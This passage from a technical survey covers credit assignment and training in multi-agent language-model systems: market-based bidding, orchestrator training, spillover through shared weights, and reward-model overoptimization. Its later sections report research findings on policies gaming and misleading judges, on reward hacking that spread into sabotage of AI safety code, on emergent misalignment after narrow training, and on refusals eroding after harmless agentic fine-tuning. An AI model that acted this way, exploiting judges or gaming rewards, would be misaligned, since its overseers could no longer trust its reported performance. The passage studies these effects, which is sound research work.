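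Eurisko's record doesn't show how well its credit system would have worked unattended. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those that were understandable and appealing. He put the credit for the first tournament win at about 60% human and 40% Eurisko.

### Hayek and property rights

Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko and classifier systems as programs that do not enforce property rights. Their program, Hayek, is an artificial economy designed so that no component can earn credit without adding value. Its components, called agents, are short programs that begin as random code, and each has an amount of money called its wealth.

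In Hayek, agents bid in a series of auctions for the right to act. Every agent simulates its actions on the current state of the problem and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then receives any reward that results, plus the winning bid in the next auction. An agent that pays 6 for its turn gains 2 if its actions improve the position and the next winner bids 8, but loses 2 if they make the position worse and the next winner bids 4. The whole reward goes to the current winner, so an agent that merely happens to be around when the reward arrives gets nothing.

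Three conditions are supposed to prevent agents from profiting at the system's expense. Everything of value is owned by some agent, no agent has to sell, and money is conserved, so one agent receives whatever another pays. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. New money then comes only from solving problems. If the other agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward that the system earns. Agents that trade at a loss go broke, and Hayek deletes them. In an earlier paper on the same design, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum adds that the market price of an agent's turn comes to estimate the future reward from using it.

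Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle that requires copying a stack of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time and using only three places to put them. Hayek is rewarded only when an agent declares the copy finished and it is correct. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, Hayek solved stacks of 100 blocks nearly every time, and its best run solved almost 90% of stacks of 200. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on a single problem. A neural network given the same function managed eight blocks on an easier version of the puzzle, and genetic programming managed four or five. Without the function, Hayek still reached about 50 blocks. It did less well on Rubik's cube, where it learned to unscramble about half the cube and then stopped improving.

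The most informative runs broke the design's conditions. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed money to appear from nowhere, the agents evolved to exploit its source instead of solving hard problems. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another test, they picked each auction's winner at random with probability proportional to its bid, as one kind of classifier system does. If an owner bids 8 to keep its position and a rival bids 2, the rival wins one time in five and pays only a quarter of what the owner bid. An owner that can't refuse such a sale has less reason to invest in a good position. With this single change, Hayek never solved more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

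These controls are good evidence that the payment rules mattered, and few later papers on credit test their assumptions so directly. But Hayek's guarantees cover only the division of the reward, so they would not stop an agent from profiting by fooling a faulty judge. The design also allows only one agent to act at a time, so it provides no rule for dividing a reward among components that work in parallel.

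### The market returns with language models

*Economy of Minds* (2026) rebuilds Hayek with language-model agents. The agents share one frozen model but have their own prompts, bids and wealth, so the market changes the population of prompts but not the weights. Xu, Qi and colleagues went further in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (October 2026) by using bids to train the weights, a method they call market-based post-training.

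Each agent in their system is a separate model with a specialized role. On every turn all the agents submit bids, and the highest bidder acts. Its bid is also the fraction of its income that it passes back to the agent that acted before it. At the end of a run, the training program works backwards through the turns:

*v(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) v(t+1)*

*credit(t) = (1 − b(t)) v(t)*

Here *r(t)* is the reward from the environment at turn *t*, *b(t)* is the winning bid, and *v(t)* is the value accumulated at that turn, including everything passed back from later turns. Suppose a run has three turns with winning bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and earns a single reward of 1 at the end. The last agent keeps 0.2 and passes back 0.8. The middle agent keeps 0.4 and passes back 0.4. The first agent keeps 0.32, and the program discards the remaining 0.08 because no agent acted earlier. The credits and the discarded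 part add up to the reward, so this bookkeeping creates no money.

The bids are trained on a different signal. The program picks a turn in which at least two agents bid above zero and restores the state at that point. It then resamples the winner's bid until it is low enough for the runner-up to act instead, and continues the run to the end. If the team does better than in the original run, training makes the lower bid more likely. If it does worse, training makes the original bid more likely. Like the rewinding methods used to assign credit to messages, this works only where the program can restore the earlier state.

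Xu and colleagues compared the market with a single agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same three tasks, using the same amount of computing. In the crafting task, the agents have to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, with rewards for intermediate steps that add up to a maximum of 140. In the navigation task, a simulated robot follows a written route. In the research task, the agents answer questions by browsing a collection of documents. These are the results on worlds, routes and questions that the training had not used:

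| Task | Agents in the market | Single agent | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting (mean reward) | Logger, Miner, Smith | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Navigation (mean reward) | Turner, Mover, Stopper | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research (correct answers) | Searcher, Opener, Finder | 9.0% | 21.0% |

The gains are large, but the research test had only 50 questions, so the difference there is about six more correct answers. The market also used three full models while the single agent used one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the credit rule from the effects of specialization and extra weights.

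Two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, come closer to doing so. Both use the crafting task and keep the three agents. In the round-robin version, the agents take turns in a fixed order and learn from ordinary discounted rewards, without bids. In the random-credit version, bids still decide who acts, but the program divides the reward using random numbers between 0 and 1. The full method reached a mean reward of about 42, random credit about 31, and round-robin about 15. Most of the improvement over round-robin remained when credit was divided randomly, which suggests that choosing the right agent for each turn mattered more than giving it the right share of the reward.

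The choice of agent changed during training. At the last step of the crafting task, the Logger's share of turns fell from about 80% to 45%, and the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%. Learning both bidding and acting worked better than learning either alone.

The random-credit result probably overstates the value of accurate bids, though. A reward that arrives ten turns later is multiplied by ten bids before it reaches an agent. If the bids are random numbers that average 0.5, about a thousandth of the reward is left on average. If they are all 0.8, the highest allowed in the crafting task, about a tenth is left. Xu and colleagues print seven decisions from one crafting run, in which the winning bid was 0.8 five times and 0.4 twice. The learned bids may have helped partly because they carried rewards further back, whether or not they reflected each agent's contribution. Shuffling the real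 bids among the turns would have separated these explanations.

This ablation tests for one of the old failures, credit that has no connection to contribution, but none of the experiments test for parasites. The closest is a trial in which agents drop out at random. It measures how well larger teams cope with absences, and a useless agent could go unnoticed in it. Training the bids offers some protection, since an agent that wins turns it handles badly should learn to bid less. But the program discards any comparison in which both versions of the run earn the same reward, so agents face no pressure to stop taking turns that neither help nor harm.

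One of the runs that Xu and colleagues describe shows how such turns can attract credit. The question was where a film called *Legend of the Lost* was shot, and the answer was Libya. All six winning bids were 0.8. Applying the credit formula to this run gives the following:

| Turn | Agent | Action | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Searches for the film | 0.066 |
| 2 | Opener | Opens a page that names Libya | 0.082 |
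| 3 | Finder | Looks for "Libya" on the page | 0.102 |
| 4 | Finder | Looks for "Ghadames", a Libyan town | 0.128 |
| 5 | Finder | Looks for "Libya" again | 0.160 |
| 6 | Finder | Answers "Libya" | 0.200 |

The two extra lookups at turns 4 and 5 earn 0.288 between them, about twice as much as the two turns that found the answer. They also reduce what the others receive. Without them, the Opener's credit would have been 0.128. In training, the program compares each credit with that agent's own average, so the Opener could still learn from a small amount. But the rule favours turns close to the reward, as ACT-R's does, and agents can't go bankrupt as they could in Hayek because they have no wealth to lose. A high bid only reduces the agent's credit for that turn.

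These agents cannot use H59's method, because they only output a bid as text, and the training program does the accounting in code that they cannot edit. But the reward is more vulnerable in the research task, where another language model judges whether the final response is correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of such signals, and they did not test it on tasks where success is mainly a matter of opinion.

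## How does training one component change the ones that are not trained?

Every agent learned in Xu and colleagues' market, but many developers train only one component and freeze the rest. Three systems with a trained planner or orchestrator show how much the work of the frozen components can change. Training can affect even more of the system when one model fills several roles.

### AgentFlow's planner and its frozen tools

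Li and colleagues trained AgentFlow's planner, which began as a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, on questions from search and mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge the final answers. Each attempt could take up to three turns in training and ten in testing.

The next comparison used four different planners with the same executor, verifier and generator. Of the six benchmarks, two require searching for several linked facts, one tests AI assistants on a mix of tasks, and three test mathematics.

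| Planner | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 38.5% | |
| GPT-4o, with no further training | 44.3% | +5.8 points |
| 7B model trained to imitate GPT-4o's planning | 19.5% | −19.0 points |
| 7B model trained by reinforcement learning inside AgentFlow | 55.7% | +17.2 points |

Using GPT-4o as the planner improved performance only a third as much as training the 7B planner, even though GPT-4o is a much stronger model. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed planner, however capable, cannot adapt to the components around it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the trained planner, unlike GPT-4o, had also practised on similar questions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of practice at the task from the effect of practice with these particular components.

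The planner that imitated GPT-4o did far worse than the untrained one. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, accuracy fell from 31% to 7%. Imitation training rewards a model for reproducing each word of a demonstration, whether or not that word helped to solve the problem. The demonstrations also cover only the situations GPT-4o encountered. When the smaller planner makes a mistake GPT-4o would not have made, it has no example of how to recover, and one error leads to the next. Li and colleagues offer much the same explanation. However, they tested only one set of demonstrations, so the result may be due as much to those demonstrations as to imitation in general.

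After training the planner, Li and colleagues also replaced the models inside the default solver and the Python tool with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 1 point on the assistant benchmark, 6 points on a mathematics contest and 13 points on HotpotQA. The planner had evidently not become so specialized to its original tools that better ones lowered accuracy. But the test did not include an untrained planner, which might have gained just as much from better tools.

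The clearest evidence about the frozen tools comes from a count of how often the planner called each one. These are the shares on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams:

| Tool | Share of calls before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search (general web search) | 66.2% | 10.9% |
| Wikipedia Search | 0% | 59.8% |
| Web Search (reads one given page) | 0% | 19.5% |
| Default solver and Python tool (the remainder) | 33.8% | 9.8% |

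Accuracy on MedQA rose from 76% to 80%. The training questions covered general knowledge and mathematics, so the planner's shift toward Wikipedia carried over to a subject outside its training. The shift also depended on the kind of question. On 2Wiki, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the planner's use of Google Search rose by 42%.

Training changed how often the planner calls each tool, but not the tools themselves. The Wikipedia tool finds articles and has a 7B model summarize them. Before training, the planner never called it on these questions, so a flaw in its medical summaries would have affected none of the answers. After training, the same flaw could affect three calls in five. The verifier and generator are also frozen, but the memory they read now consists mostly of encyclopedia summaries rather than web search results. A developer who had tested the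 verifier on records from the old system would have tested it on material it now seldom receives.

Frozen components can also perform better when another component is trained. Li and colleagues found that tool calls failed less often as training went on, by up to 28.4% on the assistant benchmark. They attribute this to the planner learning to call tools correctly. But the frozen executor writes the calls, using the planner's sub-goal and context. So the executor made fewer mistakes either because it received clearer instructions or because the planner had switched to tools that are harder to misuse. The published error rates don't distinguish between these causes.

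### Kimi K2.5's orchestrator and its subagents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator in a similar way, on a much larger scale. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model with about a trillion parameters that can break up a task, create subagents (copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and memory) and run them at the same time. Moonshot calls this an agent swarm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives its reported size as up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. It is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer has explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

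During this training, Moonshot froze the subagents at earlier saved versions of the model and updated only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for not training the subagents too. The first is credit assignment, since a reward based on the final answer would often reinforce bad work by some subagents and penalize good work by others. The second is instability, since the orchestrator would be learning to manage subagents whose abilities kept changing. With the subagents frozen, their reports become part of the orchestrator's environment, like the results of a search. Moonshot changed this environment once, starting with small subagents to save computing time and moving to larger ones later.

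Freezing the subagents left a different problem. The orchestrator could do everything itself and never learn to delegate, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. An untrained orchestrator is likely to delegate badly at first, so runs with subagents may earn less than runs without them, and training then makes delegation rarer before the orchestrator has had a chance to improve at it. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating subagents. This invited the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. A further reward, for subtasks that subagents complete, was meant to discourage that. The full reward is:

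*reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + quality of the final result*

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra rewards count. Moonshot reduced both to zero over the course of training so that the finished orchestrator would be optimized only for the result. If creating subagents adds 0.2 to the reward, an orchestrator that correctly answers a simple question by itself earns 1, while one that also launches three pointless subagents earns 1.2. Training therefore favours the pointless subagents as long as the bonus remains. Once the bonus is gone, both runs earn 1 and training no longer favours the wasteful one. The bonus has worked if the orchestrator has learned by then which tasks are worth dividing. The reward for finished subtasks has a similar weakness, since an orchestrator could collect it by assigning trivial work.

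Moonshot also limited how long each run could take, and counted time in what it calls critical steps:

*critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)*

If the orchestrator uses one step to launch three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the system has taken 53 steps. Splitting the longest job into two 15-step halves lowers the count to 16. Launching ten more subagents that each take 5 steps doesn't change the count. The measure therefore rewards the orchestrator for dividing up the slowest job. It neither rewards nor penalizes useless subagents, provided that they finish before the slowest one.

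The training tasks also favored running work in parallel. They involved searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and were hard to complete one step at a time within the limit. The prompts contained no instructions to use subagents. As training progressed, the orchestrator's accuracy and the amount of work it ran in parallel both increased.

| Benchmark | One K2.5 agent | Agent swarm |
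|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given level of performance on WideSearch three to four and a half times as fast as the single agent. But much of its gain on BrowseComp may come from the extra context that subagents provide. A long search fills up a single agent's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account, while each subagent starts with an empty one. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its accumulated tool results and continue, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. None of these figures compares the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that has the same subagents, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

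Training led the orchestrator to give the subagents more of the work, in pieces it had learned to size appropriately. Moonshot's results also don't show whether the subagents made different mistakes on those pieces or reported failures as successes more often.

### Identical executors with different jobs

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B orchestrator that sets an intermediate goal, plans subtasks to reach it, and assigns each subtask to one of two frozen executors. The orchestrator's instructions identify the executors only as "model_a", described as weaker and cheaper, and "model_b", described as stronger and more expensive.

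The reward has three parts. The first depends on whether runs that pass through a decision end in a correct answer. The second compares how much text the executors write for that decision with how much they write for alternatives tried from the same point, counting model_b's text double. The third checks that the plan is properly formed and can run. Liu and colleagues keep the second part because they want the system to be efficient as well as accurate, whereas Moonshot's extra rewards were only a temporary aid to learning.

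During training, the orchestrator changed how it divided work between the executors:

| Benchmark | model_a's share of calls, early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 59% | 75% |
| GAIA (questions for AI assistants) | 62% | 77% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 55% | 32% |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as learning to match executors to the difficulty of the task. Their configuration files show that both executors were the same model during training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They differed only in how much text they could handle at once (2,048 tokens for model_a and 4,096 for model_b) and in how the orchestrator's instructions described them. So two frozen copies of one model ended up with different jobs because of the scaffold's token limits and the descriptions in the prompt.

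The larger limit may explain the result on ALFWorld, where an executor must track a growing history of actions, but the label could also have contributed. The orchestrator has instructions in its planning prompt to choose the cheapest model capable enough for the subtask and to save the more expensive one for subtasks that need a lot of reasoning. Swapping the two labels without changing the limits would show how much of the preference came from the label.

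Training the orchestrator with a cost reward reduced how much the executors wrote. When the reward was removed, the weighted amount of text they wrote rose by 24% on research tasks, 73% on simulated shopping and household tasks, and 82% on mathematics, while average performance fell by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The executors wrote less under the reward because the orchestrator had learned to ask them for less, or to send more of the work to the cheaper one, not because they had learned to be brief. The orchestrator also learned to find subtasks that didn't depend on each other, and ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its executor calls in parallel, while the systems it was compared with ran none in parallel.

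Liu and colleagues also replaced both executors with GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator. The orchestrator's score on GAIA rose from 20.5% to 45.7%. AgentFlow's design, which they rebuilt with the same orchestrator model and executors, rose from 16.2% to 42.4%. Changing the frozen executors raised the score by about 25 points in both cases, while the two trained orchestrators differed by only 3 or 4 points. An orchestrator trained with one set of executors can therefore work well with another, but this depends on the method. When Liu and colleagues added a third executor or gave fuller descriptions of the existing ones, their own orchestrator improved, while MasRouter, a competing system, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points.

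### Components that share weights

In all three systems, the developers kept the frozen components' weights separate from the weights they were training, but that separation may not last after training. *Kimi K2.5* describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5. If they run on the finished weights, the orchestrator's training has also changed the subagents, even though their own work was never a training target.

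For example, suppose a model works as a web agent and also answers users' questions. In each role, the probability that it acts on a doubtful request instead of refusing is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is a score. The score is *w + u* for the web agent and *w + v* for the question answerer, so both roles share the weight *w*. If all three weights start at 0, the model acts on half of these requests in either role.

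Suppose training rewards the web agent for acting. The weights *w* and *u* contribute equally to its score, so gradient training raises them by equal amounts. When both reach 2, the web agent's score is 4 and it acts 98% of the time. The question answerer's score is 2, and it acts 88% of the time. Its refusal rate has dropped from 50% to 12%, although none of the training examples came from that role.

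A real model has billions of weights, and two roles may overlap a great deal or hardly at all in the ones that matter. To a first approximation, a small training step changes the log-probability of an untrained response by:

*change ≈ step size × advantage × (gradient of the trained response · gradient of the untrained response)*

The advantage is how much better than average the trained response scored. The dot denotes the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when they point the same way, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they oppose each other. Training one role can therefore improve another, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

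Many training programs penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, in order to limit unwanted change. AgentFlow does this for its planner. But the penalty usually compares the old and new models only on the inputs used in training, so it doesn't directly limit what the model does with another role's prompt.

#### An improvement that crossed from images to text

Moonshot reports that training K2.5 by reinforcement learning on tasks that need images, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems with diagrams, also improved its scores on text-only benchmarks.

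| Text benchmark | Before training on images | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The image encoder feeds into the same language model that handles text, so training on image tasks updated weights that the model also uses to answer text questions. Moonshot suggests that the model became better calibrated on text questions that resemble the visual tasks, such as counting or extracting structured information. Conversely, in an earlier stage of training, text-only examples were enough to get the model to use tools on images.

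The gains are small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 2.1 points is about four more correct answers. MMLU-Pro has around 12,000 questions, so chance is a less likely explanation there. But some of the image tasks were science problems, and any extra reasoning practice might have improved the text scores. Comparison with a second model given the same amount of extra training on text alone would have shown whether the images contributed to the gains.

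#### Refusals after training on harmless tasks

Spillover can also weaken safety training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on harmless examples of ordinary web browsing or coding tasks. They then gave the models harmful tasks of the same general kind and recorded how often the models completed or refused them. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

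| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
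| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but part of that increase came from the models becoming more capable. Before training, Llama completed only 2.4% of harmless web tasks, so it must have failed at many harmful ones because it couldn't operate a website. Refusals are a better sign of a change in conduct, and they fell in six of the eight cases. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused slightly more web tasks after training but also completed far more of them, which suggests that on the web, these two changed mainly in ability.

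Hahm and colleagues traced the change to the first few words of each response. All of Llama's refusals on harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Training on successful demonstrations taught the model to begin with an action, and a response that begins that way seldom becomes a refusal. The trained model could still refuse. When the researchers forced it to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones.

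The study shows that training for skill can change a behaviour nobody meant to train. It tested web agents on web tasks and coding agents on coding tasks, so it doesn't show that the change spreads to a different role. The models are also small or old by current standards.

#### Narrow training and conduct in other roles

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who named it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, in conversations about other subjects, the model sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions the researchers had selected were misaligned, while the original model gave almost no misaligned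 answers.

As a control, they trained another copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no misalignment, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The deceptive conduct implied by the original examples seems to be what spread to other conversations.

An Anthropic study from the same year, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments where those tricks earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of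 the time. Because they had told the model how to cheat, the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal training.

Standard safety training with chat-style prompts only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. In a system that uses one model for several jobs, the prompt that assigns the job is part of the context and could be such a trigger. The model could then behave well as a judge and badly as a planner, so a developer would need to retest it in every role after training it for any of them.

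Shared weights don't always cause these problems. The image training improved K2.5's text scores, and the harmless security class prevented the bad conduct from spreading. But the direction of the effect is hard to predict from the training task alone. Training on web browsing demonstrations, which contain nothing about refusing, reduced Llama's refusals by three quarters.

### What freezing a component guarantees

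Separate, frozen weights rule out this kind of spillover. If its prompt and sampling settings also stay fixed, a frozen model is as likely as before to give any particular response to the same input. Li and colleagues also set the models inside AgentFlow's tools to choose their most likely output every time, so that the same request would get the same response. They could not do this for Google or Wikipedia, whose contents change regardless of training.

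Any property that holds for every possible input therefore survives the training of other components. For example, AgentFlow's Python tool runs code in a restricted environment with no access to files or the network. If the environment enforces that rule, no planner can get around it by wording its requests differently.

Most test results are averages over a particular set of inputs, so they may not hold after training another component changes those inputs. Suppose AgentFlow's Wikipedia tool misreports 5% of medical articles. Before the planner was trained, this would have caused no errors on MedQA, because the planner didn't use the tool there. After training, it would cause about three errors in every hundred tool calls if the 5% rate still applied. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because the planner now chooses which articles the tool has to summarize.

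The effects of a frozen component's actions can also change. One benchmark for Liu and colleagues' system is a simulated online shop where an executor can press a "Buy Now" button. The frozen executor presses the button when told to buy the item on the page, both before and after the orchestrator is trained. But which item it buys, and whether the user wanted it, depends on the earlier decisions that led to that page.

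Training can also change the number of actions. Moonshot's swarm benchmark includes downloading large batches of files. A subagent that fetches one file at a time does the same thing whether the orchestrator launches one subagent or a hundred, but with a hundred, the website receives a hundred times as many requests.

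## What happens when the untrained component is a judge or a user?

Some untrained parts of a system also supply its reward. A judge, often a frozen language model, scores the final answer, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can become a training signal. Training tends to steer a policy away from a tool's errors, but it also tends to steer the policy towards answers that the judge scores too highly.

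### Errors that cost reward and errors that earn it

If AgentFlow's Wikipedia tool misreports a fact, the final answer is more likely to be wrong and the run is more likely to receive no reward. Training then makes the planner less likely to use the tool in that way. But if the judge marks a wrong answer correct, training reinforces whatever produced that answer, as in the two-tool example.

Let *c* be the chance that an answer is correct, *f* the chance that the judge passes a wrong answer, and *m* the chance that it fails a correct one. The average reward is:

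*R = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f*

Raising *f* raises the reward unless every answer is already correct. A tool's error lowers *c*, which lowers the reward as long as the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. But if the judge has the same false information as the tool, it passes the wrong answer, and the error does not lower the reward.

Suppose the judge passes every correct answer, and a policy could adopt a misleading style that halves its accuracy but raises *f* from 10% to 40%.

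| Questions | Reward for the ordinary style | Reward for the misleading style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% correct in the ordinary style) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Hard (20% correct in the ordinary style) | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Training favours the misleading style only on the hard questions, where most answers are wrong anyway and the policy has little accuracy to lose.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found the same split when they trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy came to exploit a judge's error on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. They point to how training scales rewards within a group of attempts. By their formula, a single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each pass in a group with seven passes gets about 0.35. On a hard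 problem, where few attempts pass, one that happens to fool the judge therefore produces a large update.

They could also predict which of the judge's errors a policy would exploit first. An error earns the policy reward only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it, so they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each kind of bad answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. For example, a kind that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns more reward than a kind that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time. This product identified the first exploited error in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six.

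A more accurate judge wasn't always safer. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy on a fixed test was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one error with a rule, and each time the policy exploited a different error. However, they had taught the policy to produce the bad answers at low rates before training. Three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 training steps, so the experiments are better evidence about which errors a policy will exploit than about how often it will exploit any.

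A judge's random errors tend to average out over many runs, but its consistent errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that the errors a policy generalizes from are structured false negatives, in which the judge regularly rejects a certain kind of correct answer.

### Reward-model overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training can go before a judge's errors outweigh its guidance. The judges were reward models, which learn to score responses by training on people's choices between pairs of them.

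Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy, trained a policy to raise its score, and used the gold model only to check the results. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

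They measured the policy's distance from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

*R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

The starting policy scores 0. The constant α represents the early improvement, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. To find the peak, take the slope and set it to zero:

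*dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0*

*log d = α/β − 1*

The slope keeps falling as *d* grows, so this point is a maximum. Putting it back into the curve gives a peak score of *βd*. The whole gain is gone when *log d = α/β*, at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at *log d* = 1.5:

| *d* | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
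| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

A KL divergence of 20 means a typical response has become about half a billion times more likely than at the start. For a response of 100 tokens, that amounts to making each token about 22% more likely. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see no sign of the peak.

Larger proxies had about the same α but a smaller β. In the example, lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41 and raises the gold score there from 1.79 to 2.24. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from it.

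Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop being useful.

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall, with a slightly different curve, when they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues warned that the curve might no longer hold once policies became capable enough to actively manipulate a judge.

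### When the gold judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the trained judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Every policy trained on a judge that gave a score straight away ended up overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With two of the judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and climbed steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

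Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had stopped doing the tasks, even though the reasoning judges had solved the problem by Gao's measure. It wrote text that misled both the judge and the gold judge about how well it had done. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times did not fix this. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

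A gold score can therefore miss overoptimization if the gold judge shares the trained judge's weakness. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test didn't predict overoptimization either. A 14-billion-parameter judge with a written marking scheme but no reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Policies trained on the judge without reasoning lost gold score in the usual way, while those trained on the reasoning judge gained it. *EvoRS* (2026) recommends testing judges on the responses a policy produces during training, because accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show that a judge can still distinguish between those responses.

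### Updating the judge during training

If a judge fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, training it on newer responses should help. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested this on mathematics problems. After each batch, a rule-based checker selected a correct response, and a language model rewrote it so that it ended in a wrong answer. The judge then trained to score the correct version higher. These are average accuracies across five sets of problems:

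| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

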